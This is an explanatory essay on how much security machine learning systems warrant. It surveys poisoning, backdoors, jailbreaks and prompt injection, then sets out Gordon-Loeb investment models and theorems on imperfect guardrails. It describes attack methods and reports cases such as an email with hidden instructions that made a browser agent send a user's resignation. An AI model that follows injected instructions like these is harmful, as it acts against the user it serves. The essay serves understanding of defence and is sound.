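# The optimal level of security risk for machine learning systems, and why it is not zero

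## What is being secured, and the economic terms needed

A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. To build a spam filter, a programmer doesn't write rules about suspicious words but gives a training algorithm many messages labelled "spam" or "not spam". The algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model sorts the messages well. Other models generate text or images. The best known are large language models, which produce text by predicting one small fragment (a token) after another. An agent is a language model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and allowed to act over many steps.

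People attack machine learning systems to commit fraud, to get private data or to obtain help that the developer has forbidden. Much of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a classification of them in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). How much defence to have is an economic decision because defences cost money and make systems less useful, and none now in use stops every attack.

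### The main attacks

An attacker can alter an input so that a model produces a wrong output. Researchers have put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that an image classifier labeled it a speed limit sign, though a driver would still see a stop sign. Attackers can often find such alterations by trial and error, using the model's outputs, without knowing how it works inside. Real attacks tend to be cruder than laboratory ones. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found that users trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently had made more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

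Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker slips bad examples into the model's training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, was corrupted by users and taken down in less than a day. Poisoning can damage a model generally, or it can plant a backdoor, a response that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, so that the model still passes ordinary tests. A small share of bad data can be enough. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* (Borrellas and Unceta, 2021) cites an experiment in which poisoning 8% of a medical dataset changed the recommended dose of a drug by 75% for half of the patients. For language models, a few hundred malicious documents can create a backdoor, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, and defending against them takes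 far more work than writing them.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate adds a line to a CV, invisible to a human reader, telling the model to approve it. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system. The stakes are higher with an agent, because instructions in an email might get it to forward the user's private mail.

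In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who writes a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why jailbreaks work. First, developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make those aims conflict. Second, models understand many forms of language that their safety training never covered, so a model may answer a request in an unusual form that it would refuse if asked plainly.

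Models also memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes extract private details such as email addresses. Even just confirming that someone's record was used to train a model of a rare disease probably reveals that person's diagnosis. Data that a model reads while in use is also at risk. For example, a chatbot that should only summarise a company's files may repeat them word for word if asked.

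The last target is the model itself. Its weights are a file, and whoever copies the file has the model. A thief can break into the computer that holds the file, or can send the model many questions and use the answers to build an imitation. Stolen weights also help with other attacks. Someone who holds them can search in private for inputs that fool the original, and can retrain the copy until it no longer refuses anything.

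### Why there is often no line of code to repair

Most software flaws are mistakes in something a person wrote. David C uses SQL injection to show the contrast with machine learning. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form that expects something else, such as a name, and a carelessly built site passes the text to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats what a visitor types as a command. They have known this fix for years, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

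A language model has no such separation to restore. It receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. Training can make the model more likely to favour the developer's words, but this is a tendency, not a rule like those a database enforces. Other machine learning models have similar weaknesses. When an image classifier misreads a stop sign with stickers on it, the error comes from the combined effect of many weights, not from a faulty instruction written by a programmer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for flaws in the way they can often audit open-source software. Borrellas and Unceta point out that such weaknesses do not usually mean that somebody was careless.

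The contrast is only partial, because a machine learning system also contains plenty of ordinary software. That software has bugs that programmers can patch, and an attacker can exploit those bugs instead.

Security also differs from reliability, because it concerns errors that somebody causes deliberately, while reliability concerns errors that happen without an adversary, as when a car misreads a road sign covered in snow. The failure may be the same in both cases, but an adversary can change how often it happens. Suppose a spam filter misses one junk message in a thousand. If a million different junk messages arrive, about a thousand get through, and the owner can plan for that. But a spammer who finds one message that the filter misses can send it a million times, and nearly all the copies will get through until somebody notices. The average error rate on ordinary inputs is therefore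 a poor measure of security, since an attacker does not pick inputs at random.

### The main defences

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks, pair each with the right response, and add the pairs to the model's training data. This makes models harder to fool, but it takes a lot of computing and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on normal inputs. More of it is not always better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which agents trained on more prompt injections became easier to hijack. The suspected reason is that a large collection of attacks can be mostly one attack, repeated.

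Filters check a model's inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. The crudest filters search for known phrases, and David C is wary of them because an attacker can keep rewording a sentence. More capable filters are themselves models, so attackers can fool them too, sometimes with the same input that fools the model they protect. Every filter also blocks some legitimate requests by mistake, and these mistakes are called false refusals.

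Limits on access and permissions are designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and they reduce what the attacker gains. David C repeats a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from a person, it should have no more privileges than that person has. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to make payments from a company's account, because the stranger may not make them. Providers can also cap the number of questions a user may ask, which slows down anyone trying to find a jailbreak or copy the model.

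Monitoring means recording inputs, outputs and an agent's actions, and checking them for signs of trouble. Attackers rarely succeed on the first try, so a series of failed attempts may reveal an attacker before any harm is done. Repair begins once a problem is discovered. The operator may take the system offline, as Microsoft did with Tay, ban the attacker's account, trace the poisoned examples and retrain without them, or train a backdoor out of the model.

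### The economic terms, with a shop

According to Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, Ross Anderson founded security economics as a field in 2001. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much to invest in protection the following year. The economic terms they used are older than computers, and the example of a shop with a door to lock is enough to explain them.

The expected loss is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would do. If a burglary would cost the shopkeeper £20,000 in stolen stock and damage, and the chance of one in any year is 10% with an ordinary lock, the expected loss is £2,000 a year. This is an average over many years or many shops, since the shopkeeper loses nothing in most years and £20,000 in about one year in ten. The figures are invented, and the table continues the example as the owner adds one protection after another.

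| Protection in place | Yearly chance of burglary | Expected loss per year | Marginal benefit of the latest addition | Marginal cost of the latest addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lock | 10% | £2,000 | | |
| Deadbolt added | 5% | £1,000 | £1,000 | £100 |
| Steel shutter added | 2% | £400 | £600 | £500 |
| Night guard added | 0.5% | £100 | £300 | £30,000 |

The marginal benefit of security is the expected loss that one more unit of it avoids. The deadbolt halves the chance of a burglary, which saves £1,000 a year on average. The marginal cost is everything the owner gives up for that unit, and the purchase price may be less than half of it. If the shutter hides the window display and fewer people come in, the lost sales are part of its cost. False refusals are part of a filter's cost for the same reason.

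Residual risk is the expected loss that remains after the chosen defences are in place. If the owner adds nothing beyond the shutter, it is £400 a year, and even with the guard it is £100.

Expected loss is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would cause, and a defence can reduce either. A shop can fit a better lock to make burglary less likely, or empty the till at night to reduce the loss if a burglary happens, which leaves the probability roughly unchanged. Adversarial training and filters mostly reduce the probability of a successful attack, while tight permissions limit the damage.

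So far the shopkeeper has borne all the losses. Suppose the shop also holds parcels for the neighbours. They would lose property in a burglary too, but the table doesn't include their losses. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. Moore gives the textbook example of a factory that dumps sludge in a river, and an example from computer security, the 2017 breach at the American credit bureau Equifax. The breach exposed the credit reports of 143 million people, and Equifax never had to pay for many of their losses. Externalities can also be good. If enough shops in a street fit shutters, burglars may give up on the street, and the one shop without a shutter benefits without paying for one.

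### A flaw is not yet a loss

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to exploit it and how bad the result would be. If the shop has a back window with no lock, but the window opens onto a walled yard that nobody can reach, the vulnerability is real but the expected loss from it is close to zero.

The distinction matters in machine learning because researchers find flaws faster than criminals use them. Researchers have evaded commercial products that detect malware and dangerous email, but Vassilev and colleagues report that those demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. They also describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Of 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, 100 had been altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred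 the images instead of using the mathematical methods in the research literature. A list of published attacks is thus a poor guide to expected loss, because it includes many that criminals have not used and can draw attention away from the simple tricks they prefer.

But the probability can change while the flaw stays the same. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked only around 2010, once a great many websites relied on vulnerable databases. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern as companies build language models into most of their software. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing prompt injection tools to use against AI agents. A company may have been right to leave this flaw alone last year because nobody was exploiting it,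 but the same decision may be wrong now.

None of these definitions settles how much risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because, they say, it depends too much on what the system is for. Yet anyone who runs such a system has to choose one, if only by default. A firm with a language model can always add another filter or remove another permission, so it has to decide how much protection is enough.

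## The rule: add security until the next unit costs what it saves

Borrellas and Unceta take up this decision in *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications*. Zero risk looks unfeasible to them in the near future, so they ask which level of risk would be best. Their answer is the level at which the marginal cost of making a model more secure "is larger than the benefit it would bring". This is a slip. In the shop, the night guard costs £30,000 a year and prevents £300 of expected loss, so the marginal cost is a hundred times the benefit, and the guard is plainly a waste of money. Marginal cost exceeds marginal benefit at every level of security past the best one. At the best level itself the two are equal. The paper's next sentence has the direction right, since it predicts that research on defences will attract money for as long as the marginal benefit is greater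 than the marginal cost. (Borrellas and Unceta also believe that markets bring firms to the optimum without help, which is a separate claim.)

The rule would hold even if perfect security were available, though they introduce it with the word "hence", as if it were a fallback for when it isn't. If the guard could reduce the chance of burglary to zero, he would prevent £400 of expected loss instead of £300, and the shopkeeper should still not hire him.

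### Accidents, crimes and the cost of preventing them

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi applied the same reasoning to accidents, arguing that the law should minimize the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. Minimizing the number of accidents instead would cost much more.

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. He admitted this was a strange way to put the question. He added together the damage from crime, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, then looked for the amount of enforcement that makes the total smallest. The *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics* concludes that there is an optimal amount of crime because fighting crime is costly too.

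Becker also reprinted official estimates that crime cost the United States about $15 billion in 1965, while police, courts, prisons and some private precautions cost about $6 billion. To tell whether the country was spending too little, one would need to know how much crime another million dollars of policing would have prevented, which these totals don't show.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argued that the decisive reason not to enforce a law completely is that enforcement costs money. He noted that a state with enough police officers could identify almost every speeding car. He proposed spending on enforcement until the last dollar does only as much good as it would elsewhere. He also counted harm to innocent people against enforcement. An agency could catch most of the guilty if nobody minded how many innocent people it convicted. Similarly, a filter can stop most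 attacks if nobody minds false refusals.

Stigler complained that enforcement agencies rarely report anything that would help to apply such a rule. The US Federal Trade Commission could announce that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants for truthful labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases. Neither number shows whether it should have inspected more plants or fewer. Similarly, if a security team reports only how many attacks it blocked last year, its managers can't tell whether to add security or cut it.

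### The derivation, with a worked example

Suppose a firm runs a language model and faces one serious attack a year. Let z be the firm's yearly spending on security, p(z) the chance that the attack succeeds at that level of spending, and L the loss if it does. The function p is the breach probability function. The firm's total expected cost for the year is

z + p(z)L

where the first term is the cost of security and the second is the residual risk. More spending raises the first and lowers the second. At the lowest point of the total, a tiny change in spending makes no difference, so the derivative is zero: 1 + p′(z)L = 0. Rearranged, this is

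−p′(z)L = 1

The slope p′(z) is the change in the chance of a breach for each extra dollar, and it is negative because spending lowers the chance. The left side is therefore the marginal benefit, the expected loss that one more dollar avoids, and the right side is that dollar. For the rule to work, z has to include lost business as well as money spent.

Now some invented numbers. With no spending the attack has a 50% chance of success, and a success costs the firm $2 million, so the unprotected firm has an expected loss of $1 million a year. Spending lowers the chance along the curve

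p(z) = 0.5 / (1 + z/100,000)

The first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, but halving it again takes another $200,000. Putting this curve into the rule gives (1 + z/100,000)² = 10, so the optimal spending, z, is about $216,000.

| Yearly spending | Chance of a breach | Residual risk | Total expected cost | Expected loss avoided by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |
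| $100,000 | 25% | $500,000 | $600,000 | $2.50 |
| **$216,000** | **15.8%** | **$316,000** | **$532,000** | **$1.00** |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | $250,000 | $550,000 | $0.63 |
| $532,000 | 7.9% | $158,000 | $691,000 | $0.25 |
| $900,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $0.10 |

At the best level of spending, the firm still has about a 15.8% chance of a breach each year, so it will lose $2 million in roughly one year out of six. Halving that risk would cost about another $316,000 a year and save only about $158,000, so a breach would not by itself show that the firm should have spent more. Spending $900,000 a year would cut the chance of a breach to a tenth of the original, but the firm's total cost would be as high as if it had bought no security.

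The total expected cost changes slowly near the optimum. A firm that spends $150,000 on security has an expected cost of $550,000, and so does a firm that spends $300,000. Both are within about $18,000 of the minimum, so on this curve a rough estimate of the optimum is still useful.

### What the calculation assumes

The derivation assumes that a firm can buy security a dollar at a time, but many defences come in lumps. A firm either retrains its model or doesn't, and the shopkeeper can't hire a hundredth of a guard. There may then be no point at which marginal benefit equals marginal cost, so the firm should choose the option with the lowest total cost. In the shop, the shutter is worth its price and the guard is not, so the shopkeeper should stop after the shutter. A large fixed cost can also change the answer. In the worked example, security reduces the firm's expected cost from $1 million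 to $532,000. If the firm had to pay more than $468,000 for new equipment before any spending had an effect, it would do better to buy nothing.

Diminishing returns are just as important, because the equation identifies the best level of spending only when each dollar buys less than the one before. Suppose attackers can reach the firm's model through emails or uploaded documents, and a filter for either channel costs $50,000. One filter alone lowers the chance of a breach only from 50% to 48%, because the other channel remains open. It saves $40,000, so it doesn't pay for itself. Both filters together cost $100,000, lower the chance to 20% and save $600,000. A firm that judged them one at a time would buy neither. The same problem arises with a smooth curve that falls slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The next dollar then saves one dollar at two levels of spending, and at the lower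 of the two, the total cost is higher than at any nearby level.

Even with diminishing returns, the best amount to spend can be nothing. In the example, the first dollar avoids $10 of expected loss because a breach costs $2 million. If a breach cost $200,000, the first dollar would avoid exactly $1. For any smaller loss, the firm should spend nothing, even though half of the attacks would succeed. Economists call this a corner solution. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that deploy AI, also finds that the best budget for dedicated defences is zero when the stakes are low enough.

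The firm also needs to know L, or at least its average. If the loss varies around a known average, the rule works unchanged, because an equal chance of losing $1 million or $3 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $2 million. If the firm gets the average wrong, it will spend the wrong amount. Suppose a breach would cost $4 million on average, which makes the best spend $347,000. A firm that estimated $2 million and spent $216,000 would have an expected cost about $54,000 a year higher than necessary. That is a fairly mild penalty for being wrong by a factor of two, but a firm that has never suffered a serious attack could easily be wrong by much more.

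The rule in this form assumes that the firm is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about averages. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, compare an investment that either gains $200,000 or loses $100,000, with equal chances, with one that gains either $40,000 or $60,000, also with equal chances. Both gain $50,000 on average, so a risk-neutral investor would value them equally. Most people would prefer the second, and a small company that could not survive a $2 million loss has good reason to be cautious too. Counting each dollar lost in a breach as $1.50 is a crude way to allow for this, and it raises the best spend in the example from $216,000 to $287,000. Gordon and Loeb agree that more risk-averse firms should spend more, and they exclude catastrophic losses from their model because risk neutrality is unrealistic for losses that large.

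The assumption of one attack a year is also a simplification. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, point out that attacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a vulnerability. In their model, each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while, and old defences gradually lose their value. In one simulation the underlying rate is 27 attacks per unit of time, but their formula gives a long-run average of 67.5 once it includes the extra attacks that each one sets off. The defender does better by raising spending when a burst begins than by keeping it fixed. The firm still weighs costs against benefits in the same way, but has to do so again whenever the threat changes.

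### Gordon and Loeb's model and the 37% bound

The worked example is a special case of Gordon and Loeb's model, the starting point for most later work on security spending. In the model, a firm wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. An attack occurs with some probability and, if the firm spends nothing more on security, succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack, so the expected loss without further spending is vL. In the example, an attack is certain, v is 0.5 and vL is $1 million.

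Gordon and Loeb write the probability of a breach as S(z, v), where z is extra spending on security. They assume that perfectly safe information stays safe, that the chance of a breach is v with no extra spending, and that more spending always lowers this chance, but at a decreasing rate, so that it approaches zero without reaching it. They then maximise the expected benefit of security minus its cost, which leads to the same condition as minimising the sum of expected losses and security spending.

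Many curves fit these assumptions. Gordon and Loeb study two families of them:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

The numbers α and β measure how much security a dollar buys. The curve in the worked example belongs to the first family, with α = 1/100,000 and β = 1. In the second family, spending increases the exponent on the vulnerability. If α is again 1/100,000, the first $100,000 reduces a vulnerability of 0.5 to 0.5², or 25%, and the next $100,000 reduces it to 0.5³, or 12.5%.

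The best amount to spend depends on the choice of family. Both curves start at 50% and fall to 25% at $100,000, so a firm that had measured only those two points could not tell them apart. The firm should spend $216,000 and accept a 15.8% chance of a breach on the first curve, but spend $279,000 and accept a 7.2% chance on the second. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, sees no reason to assume that any curve in either family describes a real system.

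In the second family, it can be best to spend nothing on highly vulnerable information, because spending barely reduces the chance of a breach. If v is 0.99, the first $100,000 lowers that chance only to about 98%. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with L at $400,000, the firm should spend money only if the vulnerability lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs more than it saves. Gordon and Loeb give the case of a company that is trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people know about the sale that the news will probably leak whatever the company does. In the first family, by contrast, the best amount to spend keeps rising with vulnerability. In both families, that amount depends on how far each additional dollar reduces the expected loss, which high vulnerability alone does not determine.

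In the model's most famous result, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best spend for both families is never more than 1/e (roughly 37%) of the expected loss without further security. For the first family the exact limit is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows. The firm in the example spends 21.6% of its $1 million expected loss, so it is within the 25% limit.

The 37% figure is a ceiling, so a firm that budgets 37% of its expected loss will usually overspend. It is a share of the expected loss, which is often far smaller than the loss from a breach. It covers only spending beyond the protection already in place, and it assumes no fixed costs.

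### When the bound holds and when it fails

The limit doesn't apply to every curve that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, found that it does apply when the curve is log-convex, which means that the percentage of the remaining risk that each extra dollar removes never rises. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 article by Gordon, Loeb and a co-author, credits both Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov with extending the bound.

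The proof is short enough to give here. Let E be the expected loss with no further spending, x the best spend, and R the residual risk at that point. At the optimum the last dollar removes one dollar of expected loss, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of what remained at the time. So x dollars must have shrunk the expected loss by a factor of at least e^(x/R), and therefore

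E ≥ R e^(x/R)

Multiplying both sides by x/R and rearranging gives

x ≤ E · (x/R) · e^(−x/R)

Whatever value x/R takes, the product (x/R) · e^(−x/R) is never more than 1/e. So x is never more than E/e.

Lelarge also describes a situation that produces such a curve, in which a firm chooses among many independent protections that each multiply the chance of a breach by some factor. A sensible firm buys the best value first, so later purchases reduce that chance by a smaller percentage per dollar. Strictly, this result requires that the firm can buy fractions of a protection. Protections for machine learning are often not independent, as when one input fools both a model and its filter. This kind of overlap makes the second defence less effective than it would be alone, but the bound still holds because log-convexity allows for that.

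Defences that work only in combination are a bigger problem. The two filters described earlier save $600,000 together but almost nothing separately. The pair would still be worth buying for $550,000, even though that is 55% of the firm's expected loss. According to Willemson, Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples to the bound using similar curves, on which the returns to spending rise before they fall. These curves violate Gordon and Loeb's assumption of diminishing returns, so they did not settle the original question.

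Willemson answered it with curves that do have diminishing returns. If b is the cost of perfect security, his curves have the form

p(z) = v(1 − z/b)^k

up to b, and are zero from then on. The best spend on such a curve can be as much as ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss. For values of k just above 2 this is nearly 50%. Gordon and Loeb's assumptions exclude curves that reach zero, but Willemson found a way round this. He kept the curve as far as some point beyond the best spend and replaced the rest with a tail that falls for ever without reaching zero. The best spend lies before the join, so it stays where it was. If one also drops a technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve, k can be close to 1 and the best spend can approach 100% of the expected loss.

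This could happen with an agent's permissions. Suppose an agent has ten permissions, each accounting for $100,000 of a $1 million expected loss, and removing each one costs the firm $90,000 of useful work. Removing the first eliminates 10% of the risk, and removing the last eliminates all the risk that remains. The percentage of remaining risk eliminated therefore rises with each removal, which is the opposite of log-convexity. Because every removal saves more than it costs, the firm should remove all ten, giving up $900,000 of work, far more than the bound allows, to avoid the $1 million expected loss.

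Gordon and Loeb's bound is also weak because it assumes that attackers do not react to what the firm does. When they do react, the best spend can be as high as the whole potential loss, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). The marginal rule still holds in all these counterexamples, as long as the firm compares total costs where the curve is lumpy or irregular. A firm can rely on the 37% figure only if it has some reason to think its own curve is log-convex, and few firms know the shape of their curve.

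### Why the example never reaches zero risk

In the worked example, some risk remains however much the firm spends. Even at $4.9 million a year, the chance of a breach is 1%. This follows from the formula, which divides 0.5 by a finite number and so never reaches zero. Gordon and Loeb also assume that no finite amount of money can buy perfect security, so it would be circular to conclude from their model that perfect security is impossible.

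With a different curve, the firm can reach zero risk and still be right to stop short. Suppose the firm faces one of Willemson's curves, with k equal to 2, and perfect security costs $500,000 a year. The firm's best spend is then $375,000, which leaves a 3.1% chance of a breach and a residual risk of $62,500. Spending the remaining $125,000 would remove that risk but cost twice as much as it saved. For the agent with ten permissions, however, zero risk is achievable and worth its price.

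There may also be some risk that spending can't reduce. Gordon and Loeb consider this case briefly and find that the 37% bound still holds for their first family of curves. Suppose that in the original example, 10 percentage points of the 50% chance of a breach come from a weakness that no available defence affects. The firm's best spend falls from $216,000 to $183,000, while its residual risk rises from $316,000 to $483,000. The firm should spend less even though it is left with more risk, because its spending can reduce only the other 40 percentage points.

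## Four meanings of "zero risk is unattainable"

A curve on paper reaches zero risk if whoever drew it chose a formula that does. Whether a real system can reach zero is another matter, and people who say it can't may mean any of four things:

- Logic rules it out. No defence, however clever, could stop every attack.
- Present designs rule it out, though a different kind of system might succeed.
- A system might have no risk, but nobody could ever know it.
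- Zero risk is available but costs more than it is worth.

Only the claim about cost follows from the marginal rule. The others concern mathematics, engineering and evidence, and any of them could be true even if the last unit of security were cheap. The claims also call for different responses, such as looking for another design if a firm thinks its current one is the obstacle, or waiting for the price to fall if it thinks security is too expensive.

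### What logic rules out

Before chatbots were common, theorists were already proving limits on defences against adversarial examples, the technical name for altered inputs like the stop sign with stickers. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these results, including one by Tsipras and colleagues on the conflict between robustness and accuracy. By contrast, work by Cohen and colleagues guarantees that small enough changes will not fool a particular classifier. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the general problem is still open after more than a decade of research.

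*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, December 2025) argues for a much broader claim, that some harmful prompt will get past any fixed set of guardrails on a language model. Vassilev, who is also first author on the NIST classification of attacks, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

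The proof starts from a policy that forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one makes a longer one that is still forbidden. For any number n, only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is more than n bits long" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

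Suppose a checker could verify a proof that no program shorter than n bits outputs a particular forbidden prompt. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first such proof the checker accepts, and outputs the prompt in question. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only 20 bits to write down if n is a million. For a large n, the whole program is therefore far shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that was proved to need a longer program. This is a contradiction, so for a large n the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

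But the true statement that the checker fails to verify is about the length of programs, not the harmfulness of prompts. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that would print the request. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts evade any policy, but his theorem does not establish that. He also gives a version for models with a limited context window, the maximum amount of text they can take in at once. Part of its proof covers the case where the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. In that case the checker is right to verify nothing, so it has not missed any true statement.

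A guard that blocks everything is also a simple counterexample, because it misses no forbidden output. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point this out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, they prove that an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy.

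An algorithm can detect every text that contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can detect every program that would do something harmful when run without also flagging harmless ones. Someone can write a program that works on a puzzle and deletes the user's files only if it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A guard that enforces a ban on harmful programs and lets nothing forbidden through must therefore also block infinitely many harmless texts.

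This is the best support for the claim that zero risk is logically impossible, but it shows only that for some policies, no guard can be both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive. Even this limit disappears if outputs have a maximum length, since a guard could then check them against a finite, though enormous, list of forbidden texts. Without a maximum length, the infinitely many permitted texts that a perfectly safe guard blocks may still hardly matter. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any pattern of ordinary use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks less than one output in a million. It passes the permitted texts within a finite set that covers nearly all use, and blocks everything else. However, no general method can build such a guard for policies that no algorithm can decide.

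Bhatt and colleagues prove a different limit, for filters that rewrite prompts before they reach a model. Suppose every prompt has a danger score from 0 to 1 and counts as safe if it scores below 0.5. Suppose also that a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. It then leaves prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If these prompts get ever closer to one that scores exactly 0.5, the filter must leave that prompt unchanged too, even though it doesn't count as safe. This prompt is only borderline, and Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions to show that clearly dangerous prompts also get through. The theorem doesn't cover filters that only accept or reject each prompt, because they aren't continuous.

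### Repairing attacks one at a time

Vassilev's argument concerns a fixed set of guardrails, but defenders patch their systems. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask when patching is enough. In their model, there are N possible attacks, and defenders test the system in rounds. In each round, every attack not yet blocked has a probability of at least ε of being found, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Defenders block each attack they find before the next round, and it stays blocked. Under these conditions, the expected number of rounds needed to block every attack is at most N/ε.

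The proof takes a few lines. An open attack survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks is still open after t rounds is therefore at most

N(1 − ε)^t

The expected number of rounds is the sum of these chances over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the sum of the bounds is N/ε.

Suppose there are four attacks, and each round a tester tries one of them at random, so ε is 1/4. By the theorem, the tester needs at most 16 rounds on average to discover all four. The true average is about 8.3, since the first discovery takes one round and the others take an average of 4/3, 2 and 4 rounds. After 21 rounds, the chance that any attack is still undiscovered is below 1%.

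Far fewer rounds are needed when each repair stops several attacks. Stopping 12 attacks one at a time takes about 37 rounds on average. If the 12 fall into four families of three, and each repair stops a whole family, the average is 8.3 rounds, the same as for four separate attacks.

Without such families, the theorem is of little practical use because N is so large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. Even if only a tiny share of them are attacks, no team could repair them one by one. Assuming a high ε doesn't solve this, because if each round finds at most ten attacks, ε can be at most 10/N at the start. As Vassilev points out, there are not enough resources on Earth to test every string that fits in a modern context window.

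The other assumptions can fail too. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can undo a model's earlier safety training, so repairs may not last. They also note that when defenders learn of an attack from a real incident, the repair comes after the first harm.

New attacks may also keep appearing. Suppose a firm adds a feature every month, each feature opens one new attack, and the firm takes two months to find and repair it. No attack lasts longer than two months, yet from the second month on there are always two open. Majumdar and Chavan prove more generally that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing and each one remains discoverable, every attack is eventually closed for good, but there may never be a time when all of them are closed. In their example, the defence in round t covers the first t attacks on an endless list, so each attack eventually stops working, but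 there is always another that an attacker could use.

### A failing input is not a failure rate

All these theorems concern whether a failing input exists. None of them gives the probability that somebody will find it and use it, or the damage that would follow. Amer and colleagues write the expected loss from one use of a system as at least

α × σ × λ

where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the least that such an output costs. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, one attacker in ten succeeds, and a success costs $5,000, the loss is 50 cents per use. If the attackers who actually turn up never find the failing input, σ is zero and so is this loss. If somebody publishes the input and every attacker copies it, the figure rises to $5. The failing input is the same in all three cases.

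### What present designs rule out

The best-known support for the claim about present designs comes from David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, who points out that language models do not separate instructions from data. He compares them to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain, and to distrust any product that promises to stop it. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, which is a more cautious prediction than some retellings suggest.

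Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes its browser agent, which can click, type and send email for a user. OpenAI had trained a model to look for prompt injections that would work on the agent, and one it found was an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks but wrote that prompt injection, much like scams that target people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026, the security researcher Ariel Fogel still described it as an unresolved architectural problem, according to Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

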